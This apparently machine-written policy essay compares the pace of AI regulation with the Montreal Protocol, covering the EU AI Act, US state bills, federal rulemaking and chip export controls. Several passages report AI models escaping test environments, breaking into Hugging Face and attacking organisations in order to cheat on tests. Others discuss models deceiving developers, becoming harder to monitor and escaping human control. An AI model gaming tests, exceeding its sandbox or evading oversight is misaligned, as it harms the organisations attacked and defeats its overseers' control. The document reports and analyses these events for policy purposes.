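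Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, doubted that a world without the treaty would have gone on like this, because governments would probably have acted before the middle of the century as the damage became obvious. The figures for 2065 therefore show how dangerous the chemicals were, but they overstate how much more the treaty achieved than a later agreement would have.

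To avoid this problem, Chipperfield and colleagues ran their model twice with the actual weather from 1979 to 2013, once with the observed amounts of the chemicals and once with production growing by 3 per cent a year after 1987. Both runs had the same winds and temperatures, so the difference between them came from the chemicals alone. The first run closely matched satellite measurements, which makes the second more believable.

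In the second run, the Antarctic hole was 40 per cent larger by 2013, and the loss over the northern middle latitudes had more than doubled, to about 15 per cent. A hole also formed over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. Scientists measure ozone by how thick the layer would be if all of it were brought down to the ground, and they call it a hole when it is thinner than 2.2 millimetres. The simulated minimum over the Arctic that spring was below 1.2 millimetres, compared with a real minimum of about 2.3. Sunburning ultraviolet light would have been 8 to 12 per cent stronger in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand and over 14 per cent stronger in Britain.

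All these benefits arrived within 25 years of the treaty's entry into force, while the ozone layer was still far from recovered. The estimates depend on the assumption that no country would have cut production after 1987 without the treaty. This probably overstates the treaty's effect somewhat, since the United States had already banned most CFC aerosols on its own in 1978.

### What the delay cost

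The amount of chlorine in the air peaked in 1993, nineteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Ozone over the northern middle latitudes reached its lowest point soon afterwards, 6 to 8 per cent below its earlier average, partly because Mount Pinatubo had erupted in 1991. If governments had stopped CFC production around 1980, when the Antarctic hole was only just detectable, they would probably have prevented most of it.

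The ozone hole will last for most of a century. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 assessment's projection that ozone will return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Delay in the 1970s and 1980s thus set recovery back by several decades. The damage was reversible, except to the health of people who got skin cancer in the meantime.

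Small gaps in the treaty are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery further. The treaty's limits exempt chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines that assumption and finds that the emissions are slowing the recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these emissions and debris from spacecraft could together postpone full recovery by up to a decade.

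Even the people who run the treaty cannot judge it by a single year, because weather also affects the size of the ozone hole. Unusual weather made the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, NOAA (2026) reported in November. The hole averaged 25 million square kilometres during the peak season. Paul Newman, who also led the 2009 simulation, estimated that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level.

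The treaty's institutions can still be slow. At the November 2026 meeting, the members could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, and they postponed a decision on licensing and illegal trade until the following year. These delays do little damage, because countries have already phased out 99.5 per cent of the chemicals.

### How far AI resembles ozone

A couple of dozen companies made nearly all of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. In March 1988, before the Protocol had entered into force, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs after a panel of scientists reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica. Similarly, a handful of companies train frontier AI models today and even fewer make the most advanced chips, so a few decisions could have a large effect, but Yudkowsky expects this advantage to be brief.

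DuPont could afford to stop making CFCs partly because it expected to sell replacements. Chemists had substitutes that destroyed much less ozone or none, and customers didn't care which chemical cooled their refrigerators. AI has partial substitutes too. For example, a laboratory can predict the shapes of proteins with a specialised model that is useless for planning a cyberattack. But developers of frontier models sell general ability, which is also what makes the models dangerous, so they can't easily switch to a harmless product that does the same job.

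Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which were adopted as substitutes for CFCs, do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to reduce them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, 29 years after the original Protocol. According to *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, HFCs would have warmed the world by 0.28 to 0.44°C by 2100 without the amendment, compared with about 0.04°C under its limits. Governments had time to correct this mistake because the warming, like the loss of ozone, built up slowly.

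The comparison with AI is weakest on this point. *Gradual harm* grows with the amount of a dangerous activity, while *sudden harm* comes all at once when the activity passes some level. Limiting CFCs a year later adds about a year's worth of chlorine to the air, but a one-year delay in preventing an AI catastrophe may make no difference or may let the catastrophe happen. On average, the two delays could be equally harmful. But people who suffer gradual harm can see that their measures are too weak and strengthen them, as governments did in London and Copenhagen, whereas nobody could do this after a catastrophe that kills everyone.

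Some harms from AI are gradual. Fraud, for example, grows as more people use AI to commit it, and each new safeguard prevents some of it. A treaty or law addressing these harms could start with weak limits and tighten them every few years, much as the Montreal Protocol did. If Christiano is right that AI systems will be useful and somewhat dangerous for a long time before they could be catastrophic, the same approach could also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because governments would have several rounds of evidence to act on.

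In the simulation, production grew by a steady 3 per cent a year, but the harm over the tropics was invisible until it was nearly total. AI models could also improve steadily until a small further improvement allows one to escape human control. In that case, governments would need to set limits based on what the models can do, well before anyone had seen the harm, and they would have to trust forecasts more than they trusted the ozone forecasts of 1982.

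Less extreme harms also differ in how reversible they are. Chlorine slowly leaves the atmosphere once emissions stop. But if a company publishes an AI model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model, people can keep copies indefinitely. A limit adopted even a year later does nothing about models already in circulation.

An AI treaty could still copy the Protocol's rules, even though AI is unlike the chemicals the Protocol controls. It could let members lower a limit on computing power or add a safety test by a vote that takes effect within six months. It could schedule scientific reviews, though every four years would be far too seldom for a technology that has changed as much as AI did in 2026. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stay out. These rules would mainly speed up the steps after the first agreement, which governments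 would still have to negotiate. With the ozone hole already visible, governments took 28 months to adopt the Protocol, and it took effect 15 months later.

They would also need a way to catch violations. After 2012, CFC-11 levels in the air fell more slowly than expected. Scientists reported in 2018 that someone was emitting the gas again, and later measurements traced much of it to eastern China, where factories had probably resumed production. Emissions soon dropped sharply. Monitoring stations in other countries could detect the gas because it spread through the atmosphere, and several years of cheating delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. A secret AI project would release no such gas, and several years would be more than enough time to finish it.

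## The EU AI Act and American state laws on AI

A legislature can act without waiting for foreign governments, so domestic laws might come faster than treaties. The European Union falls between the two, because most of its laws need the agreement of its member states and an elected parliament. Its AI Act took three years and three months from proposal to entry into force, and the last of its main rules will not apply until 2028. California passed a much narrower law in under nine months. Both laws matter well beyond their own territory, because the leading American developers sell in Europe and most have their headquarters in California.

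### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and sorted AI systems by use. It proposed banning a few uses, such as scoring people for their social behaviour, and putting demanding duties on others it called high-risk. Examples in the Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps to keep transport networks safe. A language model that somebody could use for any of these tasks, or for none, had no obvious place in the scheme.

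OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the member states agreed on a common position on the Act that left the Commission to work out how the rules should apply to general-purpose AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed direct duties for the makers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and asked for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups, and the dispute nearly ended the talks. Negotiators reached a deal in December that included binding rules. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

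Slowness improved the law in this case. If the EU had finished within eighteen months, its AI law would have had no chapter on the models that now cause the most concern, and the EU would have needed a second round of legislation to add one. The simple model of lateness leaves out how a later law can be better in a field that changes this fast. Still, three years was a long time to wait for a chapter that legislators drafted mostly in the final year.

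The Act applies in phases. The table gives the original dates, the dates after the EU amended the law in 2026, and the time from the proposal to the current date.

| Rules | Original date | Current date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | 4 years 3 months |
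| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | August 2026 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

### The duties on general-purpose models

The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a *systemic risk*. The provider of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.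 Systemic risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, much as members of the Montreal Protocol can adjust a limit.

These duties are broad, and a voluntary code of practice spells them out. Independent experts finished the code in July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began. Signatories promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and to go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that level. This is the closest the European rules come to restraining dangerous development, but the companies propose the acceptable level themselves.

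Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show by other means that they do. Signing does not prove compliance. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it described the codes as having "limited legal effect".

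Nobody could enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order providers to reduce risks, and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Gao (2026) points out in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the office can even require a company to withdraw a model from the market.

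The office has few people to use these powers. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how companies manage AI risks, therefore thinks the office should concentrate on the handful of developers with the most capable models. That seems right for catastrophic risk, and it makes the staff shortage less serious than it looks, because the office would have only a few companies to watch.

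### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Shumaker's *Client Alert* (2026) dates the political agreement to 7 May 2026, Parliament's endorsement to 16 June and the member states' adoption to 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. It delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months and those for systems inside products, such as medical devices and lifts, by a year.

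The EU took about eight months to postpone rules in a law it had spent 39 months passing. Amending a law is simpler than writing one, and here a fixed date forced everyone to hurry. Still, slow institutions can evidently do some things quickly, and they can undo a step in a process much faster than they took it.

Legislators judged in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that starting on time would have raised costs without good reason, because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records the standards' long history of delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver by April 2025. They missed that date and an extended one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard.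 By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, a task due the previous August.

Delays by little-known bodies held up the best-known part of the AI Act because its steps had to happen in order. Companies were waiting for standards, and the national authorities were waiting for their own governments. Competitiveness was another motive for the change. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announcement, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it a decisive step towards "a more competitive European Union". The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has merely bought itself time.

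The postponement also has a lasting effect. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling units of the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Because companies have an extra 16 months to launch such systems, more of them will be exempt when the rules apply than would have been in 2026.

The same amendment shows that the EU can also add protection quickly when the harm is visible and almost nobody defends it. Its ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, applies from 2 December 2026, just over five months after adoption.

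Phasing in the Act brought some rules into force early but also made the later ones easy to postpone. If the whole Act had been due on one date that depended on finished standards, the duties on general-purpose models might not apply yet either. The bans and those duties already applied when the Commission proposed the delay, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment left them alone. It postponed only rules that had not yet taken effect. Companies had already adapted to the earlier rules, so delaying them would have saved little. Another explanation is that the rules on general-purpose models affected few companies and had a code of practice to stand in for missing standards, while the high-risk rules affected thousands and had no such substitute.

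The EU postponed the part of the AI Act that matters less for catastrophic risk. The postponed rules do little about an AI that could kill millions of people, except where they cover safety equipment in power or transport networks. The delay is still a real loss for people whom a biased program turns down for a job or a loan, because they will wait longer for protection.

### The models in 2021, 2024 and 2026

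When the Commission made its proposal, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3. It could write a fluent page but often failed at simple arithmetic. METR later estimated that it succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a few seconds. By the same measure, the best models available when the Act entered into force could do tasks that take a skilled person less than twenty minutes. They could pass professional exams and write short programs, but they soon went wrong when working alone.

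By late 2026, frontier models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were trying to cheat on the test, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

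The EU drafted the AI Act's high-risk categories for programs that do one job. It negotiated the chapter on general-purpose models when those models mostly answered questions, and began to enforce it when they could carry out a cyberattack. The Act's broad wording still applies, since "loss of control" covers AI agents as well as chatbots. But its distinction between research and products now fits poorly, because the AI agents did their damage before anyone had sold them.

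### Four American bills

American states have moved faster than the EU, partly because they have required less. The table compares the four main bills on frontier models.

| Bill | Introduced | Governor's decision | Takes effect | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | February 2024 | Vetoed after nearly 8 months | Never | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut models down |
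| SB 53, California | January 2025 | Signed after nearly 9 months | January 2026, 3 months later | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | March 2025 | Signed after 9 months | January 2027, a year later | Report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Early 2025 | Signed in July 2026 | January 2027, over 5 months later | Commission an independent audit every year from 2028 |

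California's SB 1047 was the most demanding of the state bills. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that cost more than $100 million to train if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely and, from January 2026, undergo an outside audit every year. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

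Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. It also protects employees who report dangers. Developers may still release any model they like if they are honest about their precautions.

New York's legislature passed a stricter RAISE Act in June 2025, which banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators bring it close to California's law. The final version dropped the ban but still sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California does. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million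 in annual revenue, and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

The Illinois bill was filed in the first weeks of a two-year session, when legislators there often file placeholder bills and write the real text later, so the eighteen months to signature probably overstate how long it took. Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

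The three laws have accumulated much like the Montreal Protocol's limits. Each state started from much the same duties and added something, and a developer with customers in all three has to meet the strictest version of each rule. No state had to wait for the others. But the Protocol's limits kept getting stricter, whereas no state has yet restored SB 1047's limits on releasing a model.

Because of the veto, outside audits will begin two years later than SB 1047 would have required. They will start in 2028, the year by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Soares reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed requiring developers to install a "kill switch". California's legislature had passed that requirement in SB 1047 almost two years earlier. But SB 1047 might have been struck down in court or weakened, and its defeat led to a law that several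 developers were willing to accept.

### Attempts to override the states

All this depends on the federal government leaving state laws in place. Congress can *pre-empt* state laws, which means overriding them with a federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress pre-empts them.

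The most serious proposal since then came on 4 June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

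Pre-emption need not reduce protection. Two federal audits a year, starting soon, would do more to uncover dangerous practices than one a year for Illinois from 2028. But if Congress suspended the state laws first and a federal agency then spent two years writing the audit rules, developers would have fewer duties in the meantime, perhaps when those duties matter most.

In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections. Democrats then won both chambers, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027. Given how House Democrats received the June draft, a law that overrides state laws and puts little in their place now looks less likely, though Trump could veto a stronger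 one. Federal slowness has meanwhile helped the states by giving their laws time to take effect.

### Whether the laws prevent catastrophes or report on them

The attacks of summer 2026 were the first serious test of these laws. The European duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year and California's law for more than six months, but neither stopped the models from breaking out. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post".

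It is also uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the incident to California. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only when there are signs of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue either way about an AI agent that broke into a company to cheat on a test. SB 53 may therefore not cover the kind of warning that Critch hoped would move outsiders to act, even though legislators wrote it to collect such warnings.

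The European response shows how long enforcement takes even with the legal powers in place. The AI Office sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August, three weeks after those powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many attacks there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and a formal investigation could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That would be five or six months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and any order or fine would come later.

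The investigation may not succeed, because the Act exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the attacks happened. Stanciuc describes a possible way round this, which is to treat the attacks as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law reaches that far. If the first catastrophically dangerous AI does its harm inside a laboratory, a law that applies only once a model becomes a product will apply too late. SB 53 is better designed in this respect, since it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model and to send the state regular summaries.

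The laws now provide mostly information, much of it written by the companies themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that the most demanding European duties rest on the providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check, for instance, how much computing power a developer has used and whether its test results are genuine. American penalties give companies little reason to go further. New York's fine for a first violation is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller percentage for larger companies.

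Better information could still reduce the risk of catastrophe indirectly. A developer that has to publish its precautions may think harder about them, and an employee with legal protection may speak up sooner. The reports could also give governments the evidence to tighten the rules, as regular scientific reviews did for the ozone layer. But someone has to act on the reports before the deadline. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Of the laws now in force, only the EU's gives officials a clear power to order a dangerous model off the market, and they had not used it by early December 2026.

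## US rulemaking and the chip export controls

When Congress passes a law but leaves the details to a federal agency, there is a further delay, because agencies usually take one to several years to write an important rule. But in October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China without first asking for public comments, and parts of the rule took effect the day it was released. Two administrations have since changed the chip controls repeatedly, often at very short notice.

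### How an agency makes a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 set the basic procedure for federal rulemaking, and Congress and several presidents have added to it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* explains. An agency studies the problem, drafts a proposal and estimates its costs and benefits. If the rule is important, a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews the draft for up to 90 days and consults other departments. The agency then publishes the proposal and typically gives the public one or two months to comment. It must answer the significant comments, and the White House reviews the revised text before the agency publishes the final rule.

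A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a major rule, roughly one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year. Opponents can then sue, and judges can strike the rule down if the agency lacked the power to issue it, skipped a required step or gave poor reasons. The agency may then have to start again.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has twice measured how long rulemaking takes. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 important rules, picked at random from those that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took about four years on average and ranged from about one year to nearly 14. Towns (2009), who chaired the House committee that received the study, cited averages of about one year for the Securities and Exchange Commission, five and a half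 for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and seven for the Food and Drug Administration. Each average covers only four rules, and GAO warned that its sample did not represent all agencies. White House review changed 10 of the 12 rules that went through it, including the legal text of five.

The second study, GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), found that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took between 15 months and 19 years, and more than seven years on average. A quarter took ten years or more, GAO official Revae Moran told a Senate hearing, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. Experts and officials blamed added procedures, shifting priorities and the strict standard courts use to review these rules. Moran also said GAO could not always tell why a standard had taken so long.

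Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* mentions a silica dust standard that OSHA had been developing since 1974. OSHA finished it in 2016 and estimated that it would save more than 600 lives a year. An older limit gave workers some protection in the meantime, but a better one would have prevented many deaths.

### Whether rulemaking has seized up

Legal scholars call the supposed problem *ossification*: procedures have accumulated to the point where agencies make rules slowly or avoid making them at all. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined the number and speed of Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and found fairly weak evidence that the problem was serious or widespread. *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) looked at all federal agencies since 1983 and found no sign that procedures systematically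 held them back.

Earlier research points the same way. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took. Jotwell, which reviews legal books and articles, describes a study of 71 cases in which courts sent rules back to agencies. That study concluded that the courts had not significantly impeded the agencies' goals.

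Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, disputes the Yackees' methods, data and choice of period. He argues that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets, which is a reasonable test of whether they are too slow. Johnson, in *Ossification's Demise*, found that the EPA generally finished its rules within one and a half to two years, but he cautioned that the rules it finished would look quick if the agency was avoiding formal rulemaking on its most contentious subjects.

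The disagreement is partly about which rules to count. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of 13 months across the government, but workplace safety rules in the same data took a decade on average. The median also includes 22 rules that agencies published without a waiting period. For rules with large economic effects, a Public Citizen study reported in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) found an average of about two and a half years, counted from when a rule first appeared on the government's agenda.

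A binding safety rule for frontier AI would probably be among the slower rules, because it would be new and technically difficult, and the companies it restrained could afford to fight it in court. If it took two and a half years from December 2026, it would be finished in mid-2029, more than a year after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

### The chip controls of October 2022

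The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulates exports of American technology. Since 7 October 2022 it has required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and at first it planned to refuse most applications. It also restricted the equipment China would need to make such chips. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in three stages over two weeks, before public comments were due on 12 December. In late August, the bureau had already sent letters limiting exports by Nvidia and AMD, the two main American suppliers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

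A 2018 law made this possible by exempting most export control work from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on notice and comment and on judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A company can still argue that a control is unconstitutional, but it can't use the usual complaint that the agency reasoned badly. The exemption has a practical advantage, because if the bureau had published a proposal and waited 60 days for comments, Chinese companies would have had 60 days to stock up on chips.

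Other agencies also skip the proposal stage more often than the standard account suggests. GAO examined 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010 and estimated that agencies published about 35 per cent of major rules without first proposing them. But these agencies usually need a specific justification, such as an emergency, and a court can reject it. An agency regulating AI laboratories inside the United States would not have the bureau's general exemption unless Congress granted it one.

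### Four years of revisions

The 2022 rule covered chips that had both very high processing speeds and very fast connections to other chips. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version with slower connections, and it later offered a more powerful one, the H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in October 2023, a year after its original controls began, in a rule that also answered comments on those controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes a companion rule that extended the controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries. By then, Chinese companies had bought many of the modified chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

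| Measure | Direction | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: licences for the best AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter | Core still in force |
| October 2023: modified chips and more countries | Tighter | Core still in force |
| January 2025: licences for chip sales worldwide | Tighter | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| April 2025: halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Tighter | Reversed after three months |
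| September 2025: controls extended to companies that blacklisted firms own | Tighter | Suspended for a year after six weeks |
| January 2026: sales of the stronger H200 to China considered case by case | Looser | Nvidia stopped selling in November 2026 |
| November 2026: remote use of chips, and sales to five more countries | Tighter | In force since 19 November |

The worldwide rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came out in the last week of the Biden administration. It would also have controlled the export of some AI models' weights. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026, and the delay left companies unsure what applied. In May 2026 the bureau had to remind exporters that selling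 to a Chinese company's foreign offices had required a licence since 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

The government reversed other measures quickly. It stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the American limits, and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the September rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms from 10 November 2025. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

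The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on the day of publication, under the same exemption that had allowed the bureau to act quickly in 2022. It capped shipments of each product to China at half of what the maker had sold for use in the United States and required an independent American laboratory to test the chips before shipment. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia nevertheless stopped selling AI chips to China in November.

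The November 2026 rule deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries instead of buying them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to such companies. "Significant" means more than 12 million points of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 manages about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives

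1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That is a little over a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers there.

The bureau filed this rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. But the bureau had asked for comments on remote access in October 2023, so it took 37 months to act, not much less than the four-year average in GAO's 2009 sample. Its exemption from the usual procedure let officials act within days once they wanted to, but gave them no incentive to act. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests that criticism of the department influenced the timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the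 first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned that month and soon returned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

### Smuggling

China may have lost less access to AI chips than the written controls suggest, because smugglers evade them. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

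A newer estimate is much higher. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers and cooling, so that would be about a million H100s, or fewer if the chips were more powerful. The two estimates cover different periods and chips, and neither can be exact because the people involved hide what they do. But if the higher one is roughly right, enforcement failed on a large scale.

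Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in "3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony". Days earlier, Nvidia had promised to make smaller cloud providers verify who uses its advanced chips and where, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Catching smugglers takes longer than issuing a rule because investigators have to trace shipments through several countries.

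### How far the controls slowed Chinese AI

No estimate convincingly isolates the effect of the controls. In January 2026, Epoch AI combined many benchmark results into a single index and measured how long Chinese models took to reach each level American models had reached. Since 2023 the lag had averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only a few months behind. But Chinese laboratories already trailed American ones before the controls, and they can catch up by learning from published research and the outputs of American models. Without the controls, the gap might have been smaller, or Chinese companies might even have taken the lead.

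Another method is to compare computing power. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the production plans of Nvidia and Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. He estimated that Huawei's chips would supply about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's that year, and about 2 per cent in 2027. This is good evidence that China could not soon replace what the controls denied it, though the estimate can't be converted directly into months of delay. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek later said that one model had gaps in its general knowledge because it was trained with less computation.

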